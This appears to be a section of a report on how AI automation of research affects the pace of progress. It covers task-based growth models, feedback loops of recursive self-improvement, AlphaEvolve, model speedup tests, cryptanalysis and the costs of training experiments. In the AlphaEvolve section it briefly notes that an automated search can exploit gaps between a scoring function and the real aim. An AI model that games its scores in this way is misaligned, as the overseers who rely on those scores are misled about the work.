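The formulas so far treat "thinking" as a single input, but research consists of many tasks, and AI automates them one at a time. Aghion and colleagues therefore model research as many tasks combined by a CES formula with σ below 1. People do each task until a machine can do it.

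If AI makes some of these tasks instantaneous and leaves the rest unchanged, the same formula gives the ceiling on research effort, but α is now the share of tasks left unchanged. With ρ = −1, speeding up 90% of equally important tasks without limit raises research effort at most tenfold, and speeding up 99% raises it at most a hundredfold.

Automation also helps in this model by freeing people to work on the remaining tasks. If 100 researchers cover 100 tasks and AI takes over 90 of them, each remaining task gets ten researchers instead of one. A single burst of automation raises the level of technology but not its long-run growth rate, as long as ideas keep getting harder to find. If AI instead takes over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year, the number of researchers per task grows exponentially, and technology can keep growing at a steady rate with a fixed total number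 of researchers.

The size of this second benefit depends on which tasks in a field are automated last. Freed researchers can help with judgement calls, but adding people doesn't shorten the wait for cells to grow.

Economists call tasks that limit the whole in this way *weak links*, or describe the production as "O-ring" production, after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Computing is the best-known historical example. Conversable Economist (2026) quotes Charles Jones's remark that a desktop computer today has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, though its user is nowhere near 100 million times as productive. Over that half-century, the American economy kept growing at about 2% a year. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) explains that computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people still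 have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

Aghion and colleagues add that some weak links may be physical. Computers have become about 10^11 times faster since the Second World War, but power plants have improved only modestly, and the laws of thermodynamics limit further gains. Even a superintelligent AI would face such limits, so progress would come to depend on the essential tasks that are hardest to improve.

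Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, tried to measure how much weak links have mattered. They estimate that if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but kept improving the machines they already used, 87% of the productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened. If the same holds for research, making AI better at tasks it already does, such as writing code, would raise productivity much less than extending it to new tasks. To make the estimate, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks businesses had automated in each period, a step they themselves call "heroic".

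In the paper's simulations, American growth rises only to 2.5% a year by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern of automation. If AI makes the whole economy improve the way the computer industry has, growth eventually explodes, but not until about 2060. In both cases, growth speeds up gradually, because the tasks still done by humans hold back the rest until the last few are automated.

In 2025, Benjamin Jones, who co-wrote the 2017 paper with Aghion, applied similar reasoning to research. According to Jones and Tonetti, he suggests that bottlenecks may limit AI's effect on growth even if AI automates research and development.

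The main question is therefore whether σ equals 1 (the Cobb-Douglas case) or is below 1. Aghion and colleagues show that under Cobb-Douglas, growth can become explosive once machines do a large enough share of the tasks. If σ is below 1, every essential task has to be automated first, so a single essential experiment that can't be automated is enough to prevent the explosion.

### Returns to research effort

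The ceiling describes a single moment, when a laboratory suddenly gets more thinking. Whether progress then keeps accelerating depends on whether the extra effort each improvement supplies outweighs the slowdown, set by β, as ideas run out. Researchers measure this balance with the *returns to research effort*, *r*, the number of times a technology doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. In the Jones equation, when all research inputs grow together at a steady rate, *r* is λ/β.

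In most fields, *r* only determines how much progress a given amount of effort produces, but in AI research, better software also increases the effort available. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion*, argue that this feedback could overcome diminishing returns.

Davidson and Houlden work out the condition. They assume that AI does all the research and that cognitive labour rises in proportion to the level of software *A*, while compute for experiments stays fixed. Putting *L* = *A* into the Cobb-Douglas formula gives

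growth rate ∝ *A*^(λ(1 − α) − β)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The growth rate rises with *A* if λ(1 − α) is larger than β. That is the same as saying that *r* is above 1, with

*r* = λ(1 − α) / β

Holding experiments fixed therefore multiplies the returns to research, *r*, by labour's share. Suppose software doubles 1.6 times whenever all research inputs double. If experiments grow along with the thinking, *r* is 1.6 and progress accelerates. If experiments stay fixed, and labour and experiments have equal shares, *r* is 0.8 and progress slows down.

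In Davidson and Houlden's equations, each doubling of software takes 2^(β − λ(1 − α)) times as long as the one before. With their values of λ = 0.6 and α = 0.5, an *r* of 1.2 makes each doubling about 3% shorter than the last, so the eleventh takes 0.7 times as long as the first. An *r* of 0.8 makes each doubling about 5% longer, so the eleventh takes 1.7 times as long as the first. When *r* is 1, each doubling takes the same time.

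If *r* stays above 1, infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time, which is absurd. For example, if the first doubling takes a month and each later one is 3.4% shorter, they all fit into about 29 months. Davidson and Houlden avoid this by reducing *r* a little with each doubling until it reaches zero at an assumed limit on how good software can get.

Under CES with a negative ρ, *r* also falls because labour matters less as it becomes more abundant. With equal shares and λ/β = 3, *r* starts at 1.5. If ρ = −0.2, *r* drops below 1 once labour has grown 32-fold. If ρ = −0.4, it does so after less than a sixfold increase. Progress would accelerate at first and then begin to slow, even though software was still far from its limits.

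Estimating the effect of fixed experiments on *r* takes considerable judgement. Past progress in AI happened while compute for experiments was growing quickly, so the historical record overstates what thinking alone would achieve. To correct for this, Davidson and Houlden cut their estimate of *r* only from about 4 to about 3, and further adjustments bring their median to 1.2. If experiments had grown as fast as the number of researchers, the formula with their equal shares would have at least halved the estimate. They chose a smaller cut because they think that the most useful experiments are nearly as large as the biggest training runs, and that the number of those a company can afford has not grown.

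### The feedback loop in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*

In 2026, Cunningham, an economist at METR, and eight co-authors, including Trammell, published a more general version of this condition. It separates two steps that the simpler model combines: better algorithms make AI models more capable, and more capable models speed up the search for better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues call this the *core feedback loop*.

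They measure the strength of each step as an *elasticity*, the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1% change in another, and multiply the steps together. They define algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability. If training a model to a given level takes half as much compute as before, efficiency has doubled. Progress in capabilities can sustain its own acceleration, with human labour and compute held fixed, if

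return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of efficiency on capability > 1

The first factor is λ/β from the Jones equation. The other two together determine how much research effort rises when algorithms improve, as labour's share does in Davidson and Houlden's formula. The middle factor accounts for the need for experiments. If a laboratory has plenty of capable AI researchers but few chips to test their ideas on, a more capable model adds little to its research effort.

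To put numbers on the condition, Cunningham and colleagues first estimate the return to research. They estimate that algorithmic efficiency has tripled each year and that research inputs, both staff and experimental compute, have roughly tripled each year. Dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of inputs gives a return of 1.

For the third factor, Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI benchmarks into one scale. Across existing models, doubling training compute is associated with a rise of about 4.5 points, which corresponds to an elasticity of 6.5. They assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency would have the same effect.

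They have almost no data on the middle factor, so they calculate how large it must be for progress to keep its pace. The answer is 1/(1 × 6.5), or about 0.15, so each extra point on the index has to raise research productivity by about 15%. For example, a new training method that makes algorithms 10% more efficient adds about 0.6 points to the index. At 15% per point, research effort rises by about 10%. With a return of 1, this is just enough to produce another 10% improvement at the same pace as before.

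For comparison, Cunningham and colleagues estimate what AI has contributed recently. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher on the index than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent, Claude Code. They assume that AI gave engineers no measurable speedup at that time. In a later survey, Anthropic staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point (1.09^16 ≈ 4). That is below the 15% threshold, so the feedback loop did not appear strong enough to sustain acceleration over this period.

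### How firm the two numbers are

The 9% is probably too high. Staff guessed their own speedup, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure very likely overstates it. The survey also measured how much more work people did, and labour is only part of research effort. Under Cobb-Douglas with equal shares, a fourfold labour gain doubles research effort, or about 4% per point. The models don't match either, since the survey concerned Claude Mythos Preview and the 16 points measure the improvement up to Claude Opus 4.8.

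But 9% is an average over the whole period, and Cunningham and colleagues think the figure is rising, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. The latest gains could therefore be well above 9%.

The 15% threshold is at least as uncertain, because it assumes a return to research of exactly 1. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate by Anson Ho of Epoch AI that algorithmic efficiency across the whole process of building a model improves tenfold a year. With the same growth in research inputs, that figure gives a return of about 2.1 and a threshold of about 7%. This is below the 9%, so the conclusion would reverse. But research inputs may now be growing much faster than threefold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If total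 research effort is growing faster than algorithms improve, the return is below 1 and the threshold is above 15%.

The assumption that better algorithms and more compute have equal effects is also doubtful. Cunningham and colleagues cite Gundlach and colleagues, who found that algorithms for the initial training stage improved by a factor of about 2.5 a year at the largest scale but only 1.5 at small scale. Some improvements may therefore help only with more compute. In an extreme case, better algorithms would stop helping once the number of chips stopped growing. However, developers may have found large-scale improvements because they were looking for them, and a company with a fixed number of chips would have reason to look for improvements that work at its scale.

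In a METR (2026) note, two of the co-authors describe the calibration as "very loose" and a first draft. They don't think the evidence for any particular bottleneck is overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

AI could also produce what Cunningham and colleagues call a *growth spurt*, in which progress speeds up while AI improves the parts it can and then stalls on the rest. Suppose that training a model involves two processes of equal cost, and AI can improve only one. Even if AI made that process free, the total cost would only halve. Individual components may also have little room for improvement. A computing kernel that already reaches half of a chip's theoretical speed can at most become twice as fast.

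### When revenue buys more experiments

All of these calculations hold the number of chips fixed, but a better model also earns more money, which can buy more chips. Cunningham and colleagues add this *economic loop* to their condition. Some of the extra money pays for larger training runs, which raise capability directly. Some pays for more experimental compute, which relieves the bottleneck described earlier, and the rest pays for running more AI researchers or collecting more data.

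The strengths of the economic loops and the core loop add together, so neither has to exceed 1 alone. On the numbers above, the core loop has a strength of at most about 0.6 (1 × 0.09 × 6.5), so the economic loops would have to supply the remaining 0.4 or so. Counting only spending on training compute, that would happen if each extra point on the capabilities index raised a developer's chip spending by about 7%, provided that spending translated fully into more compute.

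Cunningham and colleagues don't estimate the strength of the economic loop. AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year, but they still pay for most of their spending with investors' money, which depends on what investors expect. The loop is clearly already running within a single company, but the evidence so far suggests a much weaker one across the whole economy. The paper cites a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

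The economic loop is also slower than the core loop, because new chips need factories, electricity and buildings. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects.

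## Kernels, algorithms and proofs: results in seconds or minutes

In some research, experiments cost so little that they hardly count as a separate input. A programmer can test a new version of a kernel within seconds. The test has almost perfect fidelity, because the programmer times the same code on the same chip that will run it in practice. The waiting share *w* in Amdahl's formula is close to zero, so faster thinking should speed up progress almost proportionally.

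These problems also suit automated search because a program can do the scoring. An AI system can try thousands of versions overnight, and the scoring program discards the ones that fail. A language model is therefore good enough for this work even if only one in a hundred of its suggestions succeeds.

### One loop of AlphaEvolve

In *AlphaEvolve* (2025), Novikov, Vũ and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe an AI agent that searches for better programs in this way. A person supplies a working program, which can be crude, and marks the parts that may change. The person also writes a scoring function, which runs any version of the program and returns one or more numbers. The system then repeats five steps:

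1. It draws a "parent" program from a database of earlier attempts, along with a few others as inspiration.
2. It combines these programs and their scores into a prompt.
3. A language model answers with an edit, which consists of lines to find in the parent and lines to put in their place.
4. The system applies the edit and scores the new program. Easy tests come first, and only programs that do well on them go on to the harder ones.
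5. Promising programs go into the database, where they can become parents in turn.

One of the team's targets was a matrix-multiplication kernel used to train Google's Gemini models. The kernel cuts each large multiplication into smaller tiles, and its speed depends on the tile size. The best size varies with the shape of the matrices and details of the chip, so engineers had written rules for choosing it. AlphaEvolve rewrote these rules and timed each version on Google's own AI chips. No edit could make the kernel's answers wrong, because the rules only decide how to divide up the work. The team collected matrix shapes from real users, scored each version on half of them, and used the other half to check that the final rules worked on shapes they had not been tuned for.

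The kernel ran 23% faster on average with the new rule than with the experts' rule, and the change cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. Novikov and colleagues report that the work took days instead of several months of engineering. According to Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the older method took weeks, but even then the labour speedup would be large.

Better thinking can reduce the number of tests needed, even where each test takes little computing. An earlier Google DeepMind system, FunSearch, used small language models and needed millions of suggestions, so each test had to finish within about 20 minutes on one processor. AlphaEvolve uses stronger models and needs thousands of suggestions, so it can use tests that take around 100 hours of computing. Its results got worse when Novikov and colleagues restricted it to a small model, and also when they made every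 suggestion start from the original program instead of building on earlier attempts.

Long tests make the critical path, the longest chain of steps that must happen in order, a bottleneck again. AlphaEvolve needed 15 changes to produce one of its programs for finding faster ways to multiply matrices. If each change required a 100-hour test on a single machine, testing all 15 in sequence would take about two months. Spreading each test over a hundred machines would cut the total to about 15 hours. AlphaEvolve can do this because many of its tests consist of independent runs. It can't handle tasks that need manual experiments, which Novikov and colleagues leave out of its scope.

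### Results since then

The same 2025 paper reports a rule for assigning jobs to machines that recovers 0.7% of the computing power in Google's data centres. The team scored candidate rules in a simulator built from past workloads, and measurements after launch confirmed the simulated gain. AlphaEvolve also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, the first improvement in 56 years on Volker Strassen's method, which takes 49. On more than 50 open mathematical problems, it matched the best known answer in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%.

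A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported finding better rules for deciding what a computer keeps in its fast memory in two days, where earlier work had taken people months. The payments company Klarna used the system to double the training speed of one of its largest AI models. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents a similar open-source tool that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks.

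Even when scoring is fast, someone must decide what to score. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months finding the goals and constraints that would steer AlphaEvolve towards valid solutions. An automated search can exploit any gap between the score and the real aim, so the experts have to rewrite the scoring function each time they discover one.

### Speeding up a small training program

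Anthropic has used a similar loop to test its Claude models. Claude tries to speed up a program that trains a small language model. Its score is the original training time divided by the best time it achieves while still passing all correctness tests. In June 2026, Anthropic re-ran the test for its recent models on a single type of processor, with about 30 attempts per model. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 4 times, and the much newer Claude Mythos 5 averaged about 70 times. Anthropic equates a fourfold speedup with four to eight hours of human work.

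The 70-fold gain is hard to compare with AlphaEvolve's 23% because the starting points differ. AlphaEvolve had to beat a rule that experts had already tuned, while Anthropic's program probably started with a lot of waste in it. The comparison also doesn't show how long a person would need to reach a 70-fold gain.

Anthropic's system card (its public report on a model's abilities and risks) gives more human reference points for a second task, speeding up a kernel. It equates a 4-fold speedup with one hour of human work, a 200-fold speedup with eight hours and a 300-fold speedup with forty. Four more days of work after the first would therefore raise the speedup by only 50%. Mythos 5's best result was 431-fold, compared with 399-fold for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview.

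Even simple timing tests need controlled conditions. Anthropic's earlier runs used whichever processor type was available, and moving to a fixed type raised Claude Opus 4.7's score from 35 to 51. Scores also depend on how many rounds of improvement a model attempts: Opus 4.8 scored only 33, well below its predecessor, because it typically stopped after a single round of follow-up improvements.

By September 2026, Anthropic had stopped running these tests on new models because recent ones had passed the highest human baselines on many of them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 includes an assessment by METR, which found the model especially strong on tasks with a clear, continuous measure of success and plenty of objective feedback. METR considered the model's research judgement still below expert level, and suspected that much of AI research offers sparser and more expensive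 feedback than these tests do. A high score on the training program is therefore weak evidence of how fast the model could advance AI research as a whole.

### Proofs and codebreaking

Mathematics needs no physical experiments, and a computer can check every step of a proof written in a formal language. But scores guide proof search less than they guide kernel tuning, because a proof with one gap fails, whereas a 2% speedup shows that tuning is heading the right way. Checking intermediate results separately provides some of the missing guidance.

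Cryptanalysis, the study of how to break codes, is also mostly mathematics and computing. A recent target was HAWK, an experimental digital signature scheme, a method of proving that a message is authentic. According to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), an international team that included Leiden researchers designed HAWK to resist attacks by future quantum computers. It was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review.

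In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. For a 128-bit key, for example, that would cut an attacker's work from about 2^128 steps to about 2^64. Claude Mythos Preview developed and verified the attack in about 60 hours for about $100,000. The Hacker News (2026) reports that one researcher gave occasional project-management guidance and was not a specialist in lattices, the branch of mathematics behind HAWK. Attacks on the scheme's two larger key settings remain impractical. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com.

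That cost works out to about $1,700 per hour of running the model. When experiments are almost free, a project's budget goes to the model's reasoning, and the price of that reasoning limits how many problems a laboratory can work on. Price is also a poor guide to the value of a result. Anthropic announced a second attack at the same time, on a weakened version of the widely used cipher AES. That attack also cost about $100,000, but the blog Cryptography Engineering (2026) called the two results "very different in quality".

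### Have discoveries sped up?

If cheap tests let AI speed up research, public records of discoveries should show it. In August 2026, METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?*, by Cunningham and Nate Rush, examined public counts and records in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms for a change of slope around January 2026. AI agents gathered and analysed the data. Cunningham and Rush audited the results but warn that mistakes probably remain.

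The clearest change was in software vulnerabilities, the flaws that attackers can exploit.

| Software | Reported in all of 2025 | Reported in 2026 so far | Of these, marked as AI finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 (to 24 June) | 15 |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 (to 5 August) | 18 |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 (to 4 August) | 37 |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 (to 11 August) | 26 |

Flaws credited to AI account for only a small part of the rise at Firefox and Microsoft. Some finders may not have mentioned using AI, and companies may also have spent more on looking for flaws, with or without AI. The number of serious flaws generally rose less than the number of minor ones. The security firm VulnCheck found that newly reported vulnerabilities rose 45% in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months, while those known to have been used in attacks rose only 10%. Attacks can come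 months or years after a flaw becomes public, so the second figure may still catch up.

In mathematics, METR found a likely acceleration that is hard to measure. Monthly submissions of combinatorics papers to the main preprint server roughly doubled between January and July 2026, but more papers do not necessarily mean more discoveries, so Cunningham and Rush also counted solutions to problems on existing lists. AI had helped to settle three of these in 2026, including the Jacobian conjecture, which Claude helped to disprove in three or more dimensions. They called this weak evidence, since three solutions are too few to establish a trend. Solutions to the much longer list of problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős appear to have sped up in 2024 and again in 2026, when AI was credited in many more of them. That evidence is also weak, because METR had to infer the date of each solution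 from the year of the paper that reports it.

METR found no clear acceleration in algorithms. Its seven series include the chess program Stockfish, a prize for compressing a fixed piece of Wikipedia, and the nanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model quickly. Stockfish has gained about 50 rating points a year since 2013, and none of the gains is credited to AI. Nobody has improved the compression record since October 2023. Gurobi, a commercial program for planning and scheduling problems, gets faster with each annual release, but the latest release in the data is from 2025, too early to show an effect from 2026 models.

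This is puzzling because improving algorithms seems ideal for automated search. Cunningham and Rush cite Yuksekgonul and colleagues, who reported in January 2026 that a simple model had advanced the record on all five optimisation problems they tried, using very little computing. Cunningham and Rush suggest that people may have spent far more on AI searches for vulnerabilities than on searches for better algorithms. AI companies may also keep their algorithmic discoveries secret, in which case public records would miss the gains that matter most for AI research. Some tasks may also be harder for language models or offer less room for improvement.

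### Ceilings on narrow optimisation

Lack of room for improvement can't be the whole explanation, since Stockfish is still improving steadily. But a kernel can't run faster than the chip's theoretical speed, so one that already runs at half that speed can at most double. The easy gains come first, as in Anthropic's kernel task, and each remaining gain takes more work.

Speeding up one part of a system also helps less as the other parts take up more of the total time. AlphaEvolve made a kernel used in Gemini's training 23% faster, which cut the kernel's running time by about 19%. This reduced total training time by only 1%, so the kernel must have taken up about 5% of it, and no speedup of the kernel alone could have saved more than that.

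Cunningham and colleagues express the general case with a formula. Efficiency *A* is the inverse of computing cost, so if training a model takes two processes whose costs add up, then

1/*A* = 1/*A*₁ + 1/*A*₂

Suppose *A*₁ and *A*₂ both start at 2. Each process then uses half a unit of compute, so the total is 1 and the overall efficiency is 1. Now suppose AI improves only the second process.

| Second process becomes | Its cost | Total cost | Overall efficiency | Gain from improving it another 10% |
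|---|---|---|---|---|
| no better | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 4.8% |
| 2× as efficient | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.33 | 3.1% |
| 10× as efficient | 0.05 | 0.55 | 1.82 | 0.8% |
| 100× as efficient | 0.005 | 0.505 | 1.98 | 0.1% |

The overall efficiency levels off just below 2, and the last column shows why a growth spurt fades. At the start, a 10% improvement in the second process raises overall efficiency by almost 5%. After a hundredfold improvement, another 10% improvement adds only a tenth of a per cent, so a feedback loop that depends on these gains can no longer sustain itself.

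Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to give the biggest boost where results take little time or compute to check, as when making a finished model run faster. They expect a smaller boost where checking takes more, as in designing a new model architecture. Researchers usually have to train a model to find out whether a new architecture or training method works. But these slower-to-check changes may have far more room for improvement. Between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2, an early language model, about 700-fold.

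## Training runs: results in hours to months

A researcher with a new idea for training language models can test it in about a minute on eight chips or in several months on tens of thousands. The one-minute test may give the wrong answer, and the months-long test is too expensive to run often. Developers therefore run a series of experiments, each more expensive than the last and more like the final run.

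### The ladder of experiments

The price of a training run depends on the number of *parameters*, the internal numbers that training adjusts, and the amount of text, measured in *tokens* (words or pieces of words). *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), a report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, prices an hour on Nvidia's H100 chip at $2. The costs below use that rate unless otherwise noted, though some of the runs used a newer chip.

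The smallest training runs take minutes and cost less than a dollar. As of March 2026, the fastest entry in the nanoGPT speedrun trains a 124-million-parameter model in 1.43 minutes on eight H100s, which costs about 40 cents. At such prices, researchers can run thousands of tests. *LinMix* (2026), which presents a method for choosing a model's mix of training text, describes training about 3,000 models of 30 million parameters each for roughly 700 chip-hours in total, or $1,400.

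An *ablation* is a set of runs that differ in only one component, so any difference in the results comes from that component. The runs can be any size. Each *LinMix* run at a billion parameters took 15 hours on 16 chips and cost about $470, and the comparisons at that size needed 30 runs. A mid-size run with four billion parameters took a little over two days on 32 chips and cost about $3,400, the same as about 8,500 of the smallest runs. The project used about 51,000 chip-hours, a third of them on preliminary work and failed jobs.

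Full-scale trials test an idea on a model as large as the one the developer plans to release. Epoch AI notes that the experimental runs before a final run are often called "derisking runs". Companies seldom publish what these runs cost, but the Olmo team gives one example. To choose a learning rate (how far the model's parameters move at each training step) for its 32-billion-parameter model, the team tried four values at once, each on 256 chips for 36 hours. The test cost about $74,000 and settled one setting in one stage of post-training. A full-size trial of *pretraining*, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, would cost far more.

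The final run for that Olmo model took about 56 days on 1,024 chips, including about 47 days of pretraining, and cost $2.75 million. For OpenAI's GPT-4.5, Epoch AI estimates that training used 40,000 to 100,000 chips for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The middle of those ranges gives a cost of about $400 million.

| Rung | Example | Chips | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny run | nanoGPT speedrun, 124 million parameters | 8 | 1.43 minutes | $0.40 |
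| One run of an ablation | *LinMix*, 1 billion | 16 | 15 hours | $470 |
| Mid-size run | *LinMix*, 4 billion | 32 | 53 hours | $3,400 |
| Full-scale trial | Olmo 3 learning rates, 32 billion | 1,024 | 36 hours | $74,000 |
| Final run | Olmo 3, 32 billion | 1,024 | 56 days | $2.75 million |
| Final run | GPT-4.5 | 40,000–100,000 | 90–165 days | about $400 million |

From the first row to the last, cost rises about a billionfold but time rises only about a hundred-thousandfold, because developers use more chips for bigger runs. Some laboratories also skip intermediate scales. The Olmo team developed its recipe on models of seven billion parameters or fewer, then quickly applied it to the 32-billion-parameter model, relying on results from the smaller models to predict what would work.

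### Where research compute goes

The final run is the most expensive single item, but most research compute goes to other work. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which about $500 million went to the final runs of its released models. The split is approximate because the $5 billion figure comes from press reports of documents that OpenAI showed investors, which included projections for the last months of the year.

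Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, repeated the calculation for two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their research spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Denain and Wu estimated the computation each released model needed and converted it to dollars.

| Developer | Research compute | Share spent on final runs |
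|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Olmo 3 | 8.3 million chip-hours | 17.8% |

MiniMax's figure depends heavily on one video model whose training cost is a guess. Without that model, the share falls to about 12%.

The Olmo row comes from *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026), which draws on usage records for the whole project. Development took 68.5% of the chip-hours in pretraining and more than 91% in every later stage, including 97.5% in the stage where the team mixed specialised data into training. An earlier set of models from the same institute used only about half of its compute for development. Morrison and colleagues attribute the rise to the number of stages, each of which has its own settings to try. The total leaves out 4.9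 million hours on a different type of chip, which the team used to generate training data.

*Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026) reports a similar pattern for Moshi, a speech model. Final runs took between 0.9% and 15.5% of the compute, depending on the component and the stage of training. In pretraining, 43% of the compute went to runs of more than five chip-years each, while no run in fine-tuning, the last stage, took more than a chip-month. Better planning could therefore save more compute at some stages than at others. Avoiding one large pretraining run frees as much compute as dozens of fine-tuning experiments use.

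Not all of the other 80% or 90% went to experiments, because Denain and Wu also count synthetic data and models that the company never released. They measured spending, and they point out that chips probably do less work per dollar in research than in final runs because they sit idle between jobs. Still, the shares give a rough upper limit on how much a laboratory could save if it knew in advance which ideas would work. It could build the same model with about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute, or a sixth of Olmo's. If companies behind the frontier could copy what the leaders had learned, they should spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax fits that prediction but Z.ai does not, and three companies are too few to tell whether it holds.

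Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3 times a year, and leading companies' compute has grown faster. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's compute rose from the equivalent of 103,000 H100s at the end of 2023 to 386,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. In 2025, about half of OpenAI's compute went to research and training, and the rest served users. Epoch AI also estimates that the leading developers use less than half of all AI compute. They can therefore outgrow the total for a while by taking a larger share of it, but to keep up that pace, the world would eventually have to build chips faster.

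### Do small runs predict large ones?

Researchers have a standard way of predicting large runs from small ones. They measure a model's *loss*, which is higher the worse it predicts the next token, and train a series of models with more and more compute *C*. The loss falls along a regular curve called a *scaling law*:

loss = floor + *k* × *C*^(−*a*)

The floor is the part of the loss that no amount of training removes, because text is never fully predictable. Researchers fit the constants *k* and *a* to the small runs. On logarithmic axes, the part of the loss above the floor is a straight line, which they can extend to sizes that nobody has trained. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured an exponent *a* of 0.093 in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which means that halving the distance to the floor takes about 1,700 times the compute. An earlier study that used different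 data and split text into tokens differently found 0.154, which would mean only about 90 times the compute.

To test a new method, a researcher compares two such lines. If they are parallel, the new method cuts compute by the same factor at every size, so a small test measures the saving correctly. If the new line is steeper, with exponent *b* instead of *a*, that factor grows in proportion to *C*^(1 − *a*/*b*). For example, if *a* is 0.08 and *b* is 0.10, a million times more compute makes the factor 16 times larger, so a small test would greatly understate the method's value.

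Gundlach and colleagues looked for both patterns in the history of language models. The largest changes they found came from the *Transformer*, the design behind today's models, which replaced an older design called the LSTM. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. At the compute levels of 2017, when the Transformer appeared, the gap was about 77 times. Extrapolating to 2023 compute levels gives a gap of 352 times between LSTMs and early Transformers.

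By contrast, when Gundlach and colleagues removed four other improvements, all made after 2017, from a modern Transformer, its scaling line stayed almost parallel to the original. Most single improvements reduced compute by less than a factor of two. Small tests would have been a good guide to these improvements individually, but their savings don't multiply. The individual ablations implied that all the changes since the LSTM would together reduce compute by a factor of 21.7, but a model with all of them reduced it by a factor of 7.9.

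Sometimes the scaling law itself is wrong. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published a rule for dividing compute between a bigger model and more training text. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that developers should increase the two equally, a correction now known as "Chinchilla" scaling. Later work traced the 2020 error partly to the small size of the test models. The two rules roughly agree at those sizes but diverge at larger ones. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that, at 2023 budgets, a developer following the older rule would have needed 3.7 times as much compute as one following the newer rule.

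These differences explain the two rates of algorithmic progress cited earlier, about 1.5 times a year at small scale and 2.5 times a year at the frontier. Over the 11 years from 2012 to 2023, a gain of 1.5 times a year compounds to a little under 100-fold, the most that Gundlach and colleagues could account for in small models. A gain of 2.5 times a year compounds to more than 20,000-fold, close to an earlier estimate of 22,000-fold for the leading models of the period. Gundlach and colleagues' extrapolation to 2023 budgets gives 3,360-fold, which leaves a factor of about 6.5 unexplained. Better data is one possible explanation.

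Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate a long way. Their Transformers had at most 29 million parameters, and their fitted lines run from about 10^16 arithmetic operations to a 2023 budget a million times larger. Researchers have also put far less effort into tuning large LSTMs than large Transformers. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference in slope by 25% in either direction, scale-dependent changes still made up most of the gain they could explain.

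If the result holds, it weakens the case for rapid progress on a fixed stock of chips. It is weaker evidence on whether researchers could find such gains with little compute. The Transformer beat the LSTM even in the smallest comparison, so a small test would have shown which was better, but not how much better it would be at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues warn that some methods could underperform at small scale but do better at large scale, and a developer would miss these without a large test.

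Better measurement can make small runs more informative. Small models do no better than chance on many mathematics, coding and multiple-choice tests, so a right-or-wrong score can't show whether a change helped. The Olmo team instead measured how much probability the model gave to the correct answer, which improves smoothly long before the model starts answering correctly. The team also examined 25 small models from an earlier project and 70 larger public ones to find out which tests gave a useful signal at which sizes, then enlarged or dropped the noisiest tests. This work took mostly analysis and relatively little new training, and it let the team make many decisions using models of a billion parameters or fewer.

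### The nanoGPT speedrun

The speedrun shows what cheap experiments can find and how much of it carries over to larger models. Contestants use eight H100s to train the model as fast as they can to a fixed loss on a fixed set of web text. The first record, in May 2024, was 45 minutes. By March 2026, 36 contributors had set 77 records and cut the time to 1.43 minutes, 31 times faster. The price of a run fell from about $12 to 40 cents, so the same budget could pay for about 30 times as many experiments.

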